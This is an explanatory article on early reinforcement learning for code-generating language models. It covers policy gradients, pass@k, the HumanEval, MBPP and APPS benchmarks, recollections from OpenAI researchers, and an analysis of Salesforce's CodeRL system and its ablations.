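# Reinforcement learning for language models that write code: early attempts, bottlenecks, and methods taken from games and robotics

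## What it means to train a code-writing model by reward

Reinforcement learning for code is a way to improve a language model that writes programs. The model attempts a programming problem, a computer runs the resulting program, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to working programs more likely. Programs are one of the few kinds of text that a machine can check without human help, so the idea had obvious appeal after 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 proved able to write simple programs. However, the first published gains were small. Researchers did not know which learning algorithm to use or which problems to train on, and most of the candidate methods came from work on board games, video games and simulated robots.

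### Writing programs by predicting text

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. (A token is a short piece of text: a word, part of a word, a bracket, a run of spaces.) Pretraining runs the network over an enormous body of existing text and, at each position, adjusts its parameters so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises

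$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the actual token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. To get new text out of the trained model, one draws a token from its probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with the rest from books and Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a model can do many tasks nobody trained it for, provided the task is written as a text to continue. For example, after a few English sentences with their French translations and one more English sentence, the likely continuation is a translation. Programs also suit this approach, because Python programmers often put a docstring, a short description of what a function does, at the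 top of the function, so a model that continues the text after a docstring is writing code. In the recorded Stanford CS25 lecture *Transformers in Language*, Mark Chen of OpenAI recalled that GPT-3 had a rudimentary ability to do this even though its training data held little code. He thought the team might even have filtered code out.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters and continued their next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, the code-hosting site. The largest of the resulting models, called Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 new problems with a single attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. Starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but, surprisingly, gave no better final result than starting from scratch, perhaps because there was so much code to learn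 from. A further round of training on functions known to be correct, taken from contest websites and open-source projects, raised the score to 37.7%, though the model was still being trained to imitate examples.

### Where imitation falls short

Next-token training pushes a model towards text that resembles what people wrote, but the user wants a program that works, and text can meet either goal without the other. One of the 164 HumanEval problems asks for the sum of all odd elements in even positions of a list. A correct Codex solution picks out the even positions with the test `i % 2 == 0`. Changing that 0 to a 1 leaves the text almost identical, but the function then returns 1 instead of 12 for the list [5, 8, 7, 1]. The expression `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2)` looks quite different from the Codex solution but is always correct.

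Several groups measured the mismatch with BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. When Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect programs on four random problems, the two distributions overlapped heavily. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, also saw little correlation between BLEU and success, and pointed out that renaming the variables can make two equivalent programs look different. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found that BLEU even went up as the problems got harder and the models did worse. On competition problems, a tiny GPT-2 model scored 30.2, while GPT-Neo, a much larger model that solved almost three times as many problems overall, scored 29.3. They also print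 a GPT-2 program for counting pairs of sorted arrays that has the modular arithmetic and helper function one would expect in a contest solution but passes none of the tests.

Pretraining does not optimise BLEU, though, so this evidence bears on imitation only indirectly. Another Codex experiment provides more direct evidence. When Chen and colleagues put subtly buggy code in the prompt, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. This is the right behaviour for a text predictor, since buggy code tends to follow buggy code. Pretraining also differs from use in that the model always continues text that a human wrote, whereas a model writing a program alone must continue its own output. If it makes an early mistake, the training text may contain no good example of how to continue from there.

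Imitation is still useful. Larger Codex models predicted code better and also solved more problems. But the imitation objective has no term for whether the program runs.

### From moves in Go to tokens in a program

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do what turned out well rather than what an expert did. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), is a convenient example because it learned first by imitating experts and then by reinforcement learning.

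AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to imitate human players. Given a board position, it assigned a probability to every legal move. After training on about 30 million positions from an online Go server, it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played whole games against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and no reward before then. An update then made its moves more probable if it had won and less probable if it had lost. Silver and colleagues describe the purpose as adjusting the network towards winning games "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The reward-trained copy beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games. Without any look-ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained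 only by imitation.

Nobody labeled the right moves in the second stage, so the network had to find them by trial and error. Finbarr Timbers, a former DeepMind researcher, told the interviewer Nathan Lambert that an interesting reinforcement learning problem differs from supervised learning because the model has to discover something new, whereas in supervised learning the knowledge is there from the start.

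The same parts exist when a language model writes code:

| Term | Go program | Code-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | network that gives each legal move a probability | language model, which gives each possible next token a probability |
| What the policy sees | the board | the problem statement and the program so far |
| Action | one move, out of about 250 | one token, out of tens of thousands |
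| Rollout | one game, about 150 moves | one complete attempt, from the prompt to the test result |
| Reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | for example 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 |

The tests in the last row are unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) set out this correspondence in *CodeRL*, one of the first published systems to train a code model this way. A model trained on public code can reproduce malicious code, so Chen and colleagues had already built a sandbox for running generated programs, an isolated environment where a bad program could not damage the host machine or reach the network.

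A Go program that plays slightly older copies of itself wins a fair share of its games at any level of skill, so it always has both wins and losses to learn from. Programming problems don't adjust to the model's skill in this way, and someone has to supply them along with their tests.

### The policy gradient

Ordinary training uses differentiation to compute how a small change in each parameter affects the score, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. A test result has no useful derivative because a small parameter change usually leaves the sampled program unchanged. When it does replace a token, any change in the result is a jump between fail and pass.

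The way round this is to differentiate the probability of each program instead of its reward. Write $D$ for the problem description, $W$ for a complete program and $r(W)$ for its reward. Training should maximise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible programs of probability times reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_W p_\theta(W \mid D)\, r(W)$$

Here only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters, and it does so smoothly. Since the gradient of any probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, and since the log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens,

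$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim p_\theta}\Big[\, r(W) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D) \Big]$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, goes back to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. The model writes some programs, and the training system runs each of them. For every token the model chose, the algorithm computes which change to the parameters would have made that choice more probable. It multiplies that change by the program's reward, averages over all the programs, and takes a small step in the resulting direction. The algorithm uses the reward only as a number, so the tests can produce it in any way.

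The sum inside the brackets is the same quantity that pretraining uses, except that the tokens come from the model itself instead of a human author, and the reward scales the update. If every reward were 1 and humans had written every program, the formula would describe ordinary imitation.

A toy case shows that REINFORCE works. Suppose the program above is fixed except for the last digit of `i % 2 == ?`, and the model picks the correct 0 with probability 0.3 and the wrong 1 with probability 0.7. The reward is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the wrong one, so the expected reward is 0.3. If a single parameter, the log-odds of the correct digit, controls the choice, differentiating the expected reward directly gives a slope of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. REINFORCE estimates the same slope by sampling. A correct draw contributes its reward of 1 times 0.7, the derivative of the log-probability, and a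 wrong draw contributes 0. On average, 30% of draws are correct, so the average contribution is also 0.21.

If the correct digit has a probability of one in a thousand, the slope shrinks to about 0.001. A batch of ten draws will then contain no success about 99 times out of 100, and when that happens the estimate is exactly zero and the model learns nothing. This problem is called sparse reward. Real programs are also harder because they have hundreds of tokens but only one reward for all of them. A program with a single wrong character gets the same 0 as gibberish, and where failures earn a negative reward, the update also makes the program's correct tokens less likely. These errors cancel when averaged over enough rollouts, but rollouts from a large model take a lot of compute. Much of the later work on update rules, including PPO and GRPO, aims to get a steadier signal from fewer rollouts.

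### Counting successes: pass@k and the early benchmarks

Because a language model draws its tokens at random, it can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The usual measure of success takes account of this. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. One could measure it by drawing exactly k programs for each problem, but the outcome would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n (200 in their experiments), counted the c programs that passed, and computed

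$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\,\right]$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the ways to choose k of the n programs, and the one in the numerator counts the choices that contain only failures. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the probability that a random choice of k programs contains at least one success.

Suppose one problem has n = 10 samples, of which c = 2 are correct. For k = 1, 8 of the 10 possible choices fail, so the estimate is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, the fraction of correct samples. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, and 56 of these include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The formula above is unbiased, whereas treating 0.2 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67 here, produces estimates that are too low on average.

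On the 164 problems, the largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%. This gap is encouraging for reward training because it means the model sometimes writes a correct program for many of the problems it usually fails, and a policy gradient needs these occasional successes. The two scores can also conflict. For a mid-sized Codex model, pass@1 was highest when sampling stayed close to the most probable tokens, while pass@100 was highest when sampling was freer, because variety helps when only one of a hundred programs has to be correct. Similarly, AlphaGo's full program, which searches ahead over many candidate moves, worked better with the imitation network than with the stronger reward-trained one. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because human players choose a wider range of promising moves.

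Three collections of problems, all from 2021, served as the early yardsticks:

- HumanEval is the set of 164 problems from the Codex paper. Its makers wrote the problems by hand, because solutions to existing ones were already all over GitHub, and each asks for one Python function and comes with about eight tests on average.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks for beginners, with three tests each. Their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved about 60% of its test problems when it had 80 attempts at each.
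- APPS, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from coding websites, half for training and half for testing, at introductory, interview and competition level. GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems.

These scores later rose. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) lists a freely available model with a pass@1 of 79.9% on HumanEval, and *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists GPT-4-based methods reaching roughly 60 to 70% on APPS. But anyone trying reinforcement learning in 2021 or 2022 had to start from models like Codex, and APPS, the only one of the three benchmarks with thousands of training problems, was very hard for them. Given one worked input and output as a formatting hint, the largest Codex model solved about 4% of introductory APPS problems and 0.02% of competition problems on the first attempt. Even with a thousand attempts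 at each competition problem, it found no correct program for about 97% of them. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the attempts at those unsolved problems would give REINFORCE a gradient of exactly zero.

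## How researchers from games and robotics came to work on code

When OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers had spent more than four years on reinforcement learning in games, web browsers and robotics. In much of that work, the network started untrained and learned entirely from reward. Some of these researchers later taught language models to write programs, and in interviews they described what went wrong the first time and why they tried again.

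### The bet on learning from scratch

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the original idea dated from November 2015, before the organisation had really started. The plan, he said, was a single AI that would see the pixels on a screen, control the keyboard and mouse, and learn to do any task people wanted help with.

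In December 2016, OpenAI released a platform for this called Universe, which ran an ordinary program on a remote desktop. An agent, the system that chooses the actions, received the screen image and sent back key presses and mouse movements. According to the project's description, OpenAI's *Universe*, this could turn any existing program into a training environment without access to its source code. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016) reported that the platform would include more than a thousand games as well as web browsers and other desktop programs. OpenAI wanted one agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, according to the launch announcement quoted in Dice's *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016). In *Import AI* on launch day, Jack Clark (2016), who worked at OpenAI at the time,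 described the effort behind Universe as a sign that AI's new strategic battleground was environments and computation, not static datasets.

John Schulman, another co-founder, now considers Universe a failed project. In interview remarks collected in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he says the team built many environments and tried to train one general agent on all of them together, but the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalise. He still thinks the idea was right, but perhaps a decade too early.

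Andrej Karpathy's part of Universe was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on this yet, because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never gets a reward. If a task takes five correct actions in a row, and an untrained agent has a one in a hundred chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in ten billion attempts. Karpathy thought the problem was that the network had no useful representations, meaning internal knowledge of what the things on a web page are. Developers of computer-using agents now start from a large language model, which gets these representations from pretraining.

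On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Schulman gave a similar account of World of Bits, an early OpenAI project on controlling web browsers. The agents had to work from raw pixels, which went badly, and OpenAI abandoned the subject for a few years. OpenAI returned to it in 2021 with WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by looking things up on the web. WebGPT read pages as text and issued text commands to search, click or quote a passage. It learned first by imitating people doing the task, then through reinforcement learning. Schulman recalled that a first version, which answered trivia questions, worked quite easily.

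Karpathy calls the whole period of game playing a misstep, since he never saw how games would lead to something that could do an accountant's job, while Schulman mainly faults the timing. Later events support Schulman, at least on computer use. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, had crossed the threshold in that area, and he connected this to the 2015 plan. But Karpathy and Schulman both describe agents that had too little to build on, and neither suggests that more reward training from scratch would have fixed it.

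### Why OpenAI closed its robotics team

OpenAI also invested in robotics. Its robotics team became known for training a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the team, revealed that he had disbanded it in an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast, *What could make AI conscious?* Oitzman (2021) reported the news that July in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*.

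Zaremba said the team had first believed that self-generated data and reinforcement learning could take it very far. He later came to think that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", and that other techniques might then follow. The hundred is a figure of speech, but a large gap would make sense, because every token of existing text provides a learning signal in pretraining, while a robot trained by reward must complete an entire attempt to get one number.

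AlphaGo had already used imitation followed by reward in 2016, but it imitated experts only at Go, the one game it was going to play. GPT-3 had learned from text on almost every subject. Zaremba's team had no comparable collection of data for robots.

Zaremba saw two ways to get one. Someone might find a natural way to collect robot data in bulk, or researchers might first build video models as powerful as the text models of the time. But video takes orders of magnitude more compute than text, and a model of the necessary size would be hard to run fast enough to control a robot. He preferred to work in fields with one or two open problems, and robotics had several.

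He told Gradient Dissent that he believed quite strongly in the team's approach of using reinforcement learning on robots, and that a robotics company would probably have continued with it. But OpenAI was trying to build general intelligence, and he thought some components were missing for that.

Robotics lacked data, but programmers had already put an enormous amount of code online. Code was also easier to reward than most other text. Schulman told TalkRL that GPT-3 had "blown away" his expectations and that he then wanted to make language models useful, which meant finding a reward for them. In a reinforcement learning benchmark, the researcher programs the reward. For most real tasks, people have to judge what the model did, and their judgments have consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Unit tests give researchers a programmed reward, like the score in a game, for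 work that people want done.

Zaremba led OpenAI's robotics work before heading its language and code-generation teams, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Wojciech Zaremba*.

### From the robot hand to Codex

Jerry Tworek also moved from robotics to code. A mathematician by inclination and a former quantitative trader, he joined OpenAI in 2019. On his website, he takes credit for one of the core breakthroughs behind the robot hand. He then carried out all stages of the research for the model behind GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool released in June 2021, and was the primary contributor to Codex.

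The computer science bibliography dblp lists Tworek and Zaremba on both the 2019 paper on the robot hand and the 2021 paper on Codex. Matthias Plappert, who also co-wrote the robot-hand paper, joined Tworek and Schulman on *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* later in 2021. Tworek says this project applied some ideas his team had developed while teaching language models to program.

Tworek later led the team that trained o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. The project was called Q* and then Strawberry before its release in September 2024, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He then helped build o3 and the second OpenAI product named Codex, an agent that makes changes to code repositories by itself. He left OpenAI in January 2026. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reported that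 his new laboratory is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The published record doesn't show that methods from the robot hand went into Codex, so it doesn't support reading this career as a single project that led from the robot hand through Codex to o1. Chen and colleagues describe training Codex only by imitation, without rewards for the programs it wrote. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, who also co-wrote the robot-hand paper, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that some ideas from robotics later influenced large language models, but he did not say which ideas or when.

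### Nair on a decade of benchmarks

Ashvin Nair came to code from academic robotics. In 2017 he was a robotics intern at OpenAI, which he remembers as just robotics, the Dota 2 project (which trained agents to play a team video game) and about 15 interns. He then spent five years on a doctorate at Berkeley with Sergey Levine, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning for robots. GPT-3 came out partway through and made him feel he was missing something. He was burnt out and hoping for a quiet research lab when he joined OpenAI's code-generation team in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out.

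The team had shipped Codex and by then was working on programming contests and on getting models to use tools. In Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Nair said that a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, seemed so remote in 2022 that he would have taken it to mean AI was solved. He thinks robotics prepares people well for the move because it is hard to get anything to work on a robot, and those who manage it have learned to be stubborn and to look at a lot of data.

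Nair is more critical of the research from his early career. Reinforcement learning attracted great excitement from about 2015, after DeepMind's DQN learned to play Atari games. Much of the enthusiasm in his field was for off-policy learning, in which a model learns from another policy's attempts, and for value functions, which predict how well an attempt will go. Papers reported steady progress on both, but Nair now thinks researchers had "overfit to the benchmarks pretty heavily" and that few people use the results today.

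His explanation starts with the adjustable settings that came with each new method. Researchers tuned these, often without quite meaning to, until the method did well on the standard tasks. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one but has four settings with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the chance errors are independent, the best of the 81 combinations will on average score about 12 points above the method's true score. A researcher who honestly reports that result will appear to have found a large improvement.

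Nair says everyone knew this happened to some extent in individual papers. They found it harder to see that the whole community was doing it together. The ideas that survived were those that happened to do well on the shared benchmarks. Academic incentives made the problem worse, because simple ideas that worked earned less credit than mathematical ones, which tended to have more settings to tune. The methods that lasted had few settings and improved with more compute.

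This is one participant's recollection, and he admits that it isn't exactly clear why the favoured methods didn't work out. His account has some credibility because he was criticising his own field. Researchers may have overfitted their methods to the benchmarks, but there is another possible explanation. A method can improve a small network that controls a simulated robot and still not help a language model with billions of parameters, which has already learned a lot in pretraining. Under either explanation, a good score on the standard benchmarks was weak evidence in 2021 that a method would also work for code.

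Nair still sees a limit to reinforcement learning when it starts from a language model instead of an untrained network. In his experience, it can make the model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, but the gains don't spread far beyond them. He thinks this explains why OpenAI's models eventually reached gold-medal level in programming contests while most programming jobs still needed people. The builders of Universe had hoped that training on enough environments would produce general skill. Nair, who had moved to the coding-tool company Cursor by the time of the interview, concludes instead that developers should include the tasks they care about in training.

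### Asking GPT-3 to reason

Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI in 2021 to work on reasoning, and one of his first projects was to see how far GPT-3 could get if he simply asked it to think. He showed slides from that time in a talk, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). In one problem, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. Asked for the total weight, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and added them to get the correct answer, 322.

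Other examples were less convincing. GPT-3 often said there was one musical instrument among a clarinet, a piano and a dog. When told to think first, it correctly excluded the dog but also excluded the piano, and again answered one. It answered two only when the prompt also asked it to break the problem down step by step. In a third test, GPT-3 had to count the objects in a long list. It answered 20 and gave a probability of only 2% to 14, which Parascandolo thought was the right answer. With step-by-step instructions, it went through the items and got 14.

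Prompts like these raised GPT-3's success rate on a set of maths problems without further training. This suggested that the model already had some of the necessary ability but rarely used it when it had to answer immediately, and that reinforcement learning could build on that ability.

The prompts were not robust, though, and GPT-3 could not reason usefully for long. More imitation was unlikely to help much, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that people mostly publish the finished product, and the model had to work out the thinking for itself. Parascandolo says many people hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own way of reasoning, and that OpenAI eventually achieved this with o1.

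McGrew says OpenAI first experimented with giving models extra computation when they answer in about 2020, and began serious work on reasoning in 2021. Nair says Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, two of OpenAI's leading researchers, had long been convinced that reinforcement learning was the way forward, and the company kept returning to it in different forms until it began to work around 2023. A fairly small model helped persuade people when, after reinforcement learning, it wrote interesting chains of reasoning and did surprisingly well on maths.

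These are memories from people who worked at one company. Most were recorded after o1 had succeeded, so people may have remembered early hopes as plans. The memories leave out whether anyone at OpenAI rewarded a code model for passing tests between 2020 and 2022 and, if so, which algorithm and problems they used and how often it failed. The laboratories have published little about their internal trials from that period. Nair describes the code-generation team in late 2022 as working on programming contests and tool use, but does not describe its training method.

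## The first published training systems, 2022 to 2023

Researchers outside OpenAI documented their experiments more fully. Before GPT-3, those who used rewards to train networks to write programs worked with small special-purpose languages. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The network saw five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after some program ran, and had to write a program that produced those five changes and a sixth that it hadn't seen. Many programs can do this, but training the network to imitate one reference program treats all the others as mistakes, a problem that Bunel and colleagues call program aliasing. For example, if the reference program repeats some commands four times, a loop that runs until the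 robot finds a marker may have the same effect on the given grids, in which case reward training counts both programs as correct.

After supervised training on a million examples, the network's top-ranked program was correct for 71.9% of test problems. Further training with plain REINFORCE lowered this to 68.4%. A network that has already learned by imitation tends to sample the same few programs repeatedly, so Bunel and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which extends several candidate programs in parallel and keeps the most probable. This raised the score to 75.7%, and adding terms that rewarded variety and short running time raised it to 77.1%. With only 10,000 examples, the beam-search version doubled the supervised score from 12.6% to 25.3%, while plain REINFORCE fell to zero. Reward training did not work well when it started from an untrained network. Its advantage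 also disappeared when the network could offer 50 programs per problem, where supervised training reached 86.4%, slightly more than any reward-trained version. Reward training had mostly taught the network to rank a correct program first, and the network could often find one without it.

### How CodeRL trains a model

Le and colleagues at Salesforce used reinforcement learning to train a model to write Python programs from English descriptions. Their system, CodeRL, used the 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5, in which one part of the network reads the problem and another writes the program token by token. They trained it on the 5,000 training problems in APPS, the benchmark that had been hard for Codex.

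Training begins with a warm start, in which the model makes up to ten passes through the training problems and learns to imitate the reference solutions by next-token prediction. Without this step, successes would be even rarer, and Le and colleagues also worried that the model and the second network described below would destabilise each other.

The warm-started model then writes programs of its own, and the training system runs them against the unit tests. The outcome determines the return, which is the reward for the finished attempt:

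$$r(W) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if } W \text{ does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{if } W \text{ crashes while running} \\ -0.3 & \text{if } W \text{ runs but fails a test} \\ +1.0 & \text{if } W \text{ passes every test} \end{cases}$$

Python code fails to compile when the interpreter cannot parse the file, perhaps because a bracket is missing. Le and colleagues chose the four numbers by hand.

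CodeRL compares the return of each sampled program $W$ with that of a baseline program $W^b$. The model writes $W^b$ greedily for the same problem, taking the most probable token at every step. The update depends on the difference $r(W) - r(W^b)$. If the greedy program crashes and receives −0.6, while the sampled program runs but fails one test and receives −0.3, the difference is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. The update therefore makes the sampled program more likely even though it is wrong. If the greedy program had passed every test, the difference would have been −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3, and the update would have made the sampled program much less likely.

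Le and colleagues wanted the model to learn from imperfect programs. The model rarely solved an APPS problem, so with the raw returns almost every update would have lowered the probability of whatever it had just written, including programs that improved on its usual attempt. With the baseline, the model can first learn to write code that parses, then code that runs, and eventually code that works.

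In plain REINFORCE, subtracting the greedy program's reward as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because a reward that is the same for every program has no effect on average. But CodeRL samples only one program per problem for each update, which is too few to average over, so the sign of the difference between the sampled and greedy programs' rewards matters a great deal. One drawback is that when both programs have the same outcome, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This must happen often on hard problems, where both programs usually fail.

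The difference still applies one number to the whole program, including the parts that are correct. CodeRL therefore includes a critic, a smaller network that predicts from the problem and the program which of the four outcomes occurred. Le and colleagues trained it on sampled programs with known outcomes and on reference solutions labelled as passing, while keeping the program-writing model fixed. A critic built from the smallest GPT-2 model predicted the outcome correctly more than 75% of the time.

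The critic can also make a prediction at each token. The probability it gives there to the outcome that really occurred, written $\hat q(w_t)$, sets that token's share of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{rl} \approx -\big(r(W) - r(W^b)\big) \sum_t \hat q(w_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)$$

The loss has a minus sign because training minimises it. In the example above, suppose the critic gives "failed a test" a probability of 0.9 at one token and 0.2 at another. The first token gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the second gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

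CodeRL uses its critic in an unusual way. In most methods from games and robotics, the critic predicts the return, and the algorithm uses that prediction as the baseline. In CodeRL, the greedy program provides the baseline, and the critic only divides the credit among the tokens. As a result, when CodeRL reinforces a wrong program, it most strongly reinforces the tokens that look typical of a program that runs but gives a wrong answer. Such programs are an improvement for a model whose programs usually crash, but the user wants correct ones.

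The last ingredient keeps this in check. Alongside the reward loss, CodeRL continues to apply the ordinary imitation loss on the reference solutions, with equal weight:

$$L = L_{ce} + L_{rl}$$

Here $L_{ce}$ is the next-token loss from the warm start. It always pulls the model towards correct programs, whatever the sampled ones were like.

### Repairing programs at test time

CodeRL also has a procedure for improving programs after training, which Le and colleagues call critic sampling. Contest problems usually include a few example inputs and outputs, which anyone attempting the problem may use. The hidden tests that decide the final score are more thorough. CodeRL writes a batch of programs, runs them on the examples, and then does one of two things.

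If some programs pass the examples, CodeRL refines them. A second critic, trained only to tell passing programs from failing ones, estimates at each token how likely the program is to pass. CodeRL cuts the program where this estimate is highest, or earlier if the critic predicts failure before that point, and the model writes a new ending. If every program fails the examples, CodeRL first attempts a repair. The critic selects the most promising failed program, and a separate repair model receives it along with the problem and the type of error. Le and colleagues trained this repair model on failed programs left over from the reward training, using the reference solutions as corrections. They allowed at most one round of repair and one of refinement.

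In one APPS problem, the task is to find the greatest common divisor of the factorials of two numbers. The supervised model's program wrongly computed the greatest common divisor of the numbers themselves. The reward-trained model wrote a correct program, but it calculated both factorials and took too long on very large inputs. After refinement, the program calculated only the factorial of the smaller number, which is the answer because it divides the larger factorial. This version passed all the hidden tests.

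### What reinforcement learning added

The complete CodeRL system solved 2.69% of the APPS test problems at pass@1 and 20.98% at pass@1000. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 0.92% and 7.87%, respectively. Salesforce AI Research emphasised in its announcement that CodeRL had outperformed much larger models.

The comparison with Codex is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, however, because nobody had fine-tuned Codex on APPS. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, an older and much weaker model, reached 12.32% at pass@1000 after supervised training on APPS, well above Codex. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, reached 1.82% at pass@1 and 17.63% at pass@1000 after the same kind of training. Fine-tuning on APPS therefore accounts for much of CodeRL's lead over Codex, at least when the model has many attempts.

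Le and colleagues also published ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a system at a time. Together these separate the gains from pretraining, reward and repair. All the rows below use the 770-million-parameter model:

| Version | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining, then supervised training on APPS | 1.30% | 1.72% |
| Add a Python collection ten times as large to the pretraining | 1.56% | 2.06% |
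| Also pretrain on next-token prediction, not only on filling gaps | 2.00% | 2.90% |
| Add reinforcement learning | 2.20% | 3.10% |
| Add refinement and repair at test time | 2.69% | 6.81% |

Better pretraining raised pass@1 by 0.70 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by another 0.20, from 100 solved problems to 110 out of 5,000. The gain from reinforcement learning is about the same size as the chance error for a 2% score on that many problems. The same method also raised the score of a different model, GPT-Neo, from 1.12% to 1.44%, which makes it less likely that the gain was pure luck.

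The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Le and colleagues used beam search for the ablations and random sampling for the complete system. More importantly, an "attempt" in the complete system can include writing several programs, running them on the examples and rewriting some of them. The comparison is cleaner at pass@1000, where the reward-trained model scored 17.78% without critic sampling, 19.36% with refinement only, and 20.98% with repair as well. The total gain of 3.2 percentage points is about 160 more problems solved, without any change to the model that wrote the first drafts.

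CodeRL's small gain from reward also depended on both its critic and its baseline. Without the critic, pass@1 was 1.62%, and without the baseline it was 1.36%. A simple rule that gave earlier tokens more weight than later ones scored 1.64%, about the same as having no critic. All three scores are below the 2.00% that the model had reached after the warm start, so reward training lowered the score when either part was missing.

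The imitation loss mattered too. With the reward loss alone, the model's score dropped to 1.64%, and Le and colleagues report that the gradients became vanishingly small. The many comparisons that end in a draw may have contributed. With more imitation alone, the model overfitted the training solutions and its score dropped to 1.50%. Adding the model's own sampled programs and treating them all as correct brought the score back to 1.76%. Some of CodeRL's benefit over continued imitation may therefore come from training on more varied programs, whether or not they work.

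Results on MBPP, the collection of short beginners' tasks, are a little more encouraging. Le and colleagues tested their APPS-trained models on it without further training. The supervised model solved 60.2% of the problems within 80 attempts, and reward training raised this to 63.0%. That beat the 61.4% of a 137-billion-parameter model trained on MBPP itself, but the supervised model was only 1.2 points behind that model.

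A later attempt to reproduce CodeRL casts doubt on even these gains. In *RLTF*, a paper on a rival system with more detailed test feedback, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) ran the released CodeRL model on APPS with ordinary random sampling and no repair. It scored 1.30% at pass@1 and 3.32% at pass@5, compared with 1.30% and 3.39% for their own supervised version of CodeT5. At pass@1000 they list 17.78% for CodeRL and 17.80% for supervised training.

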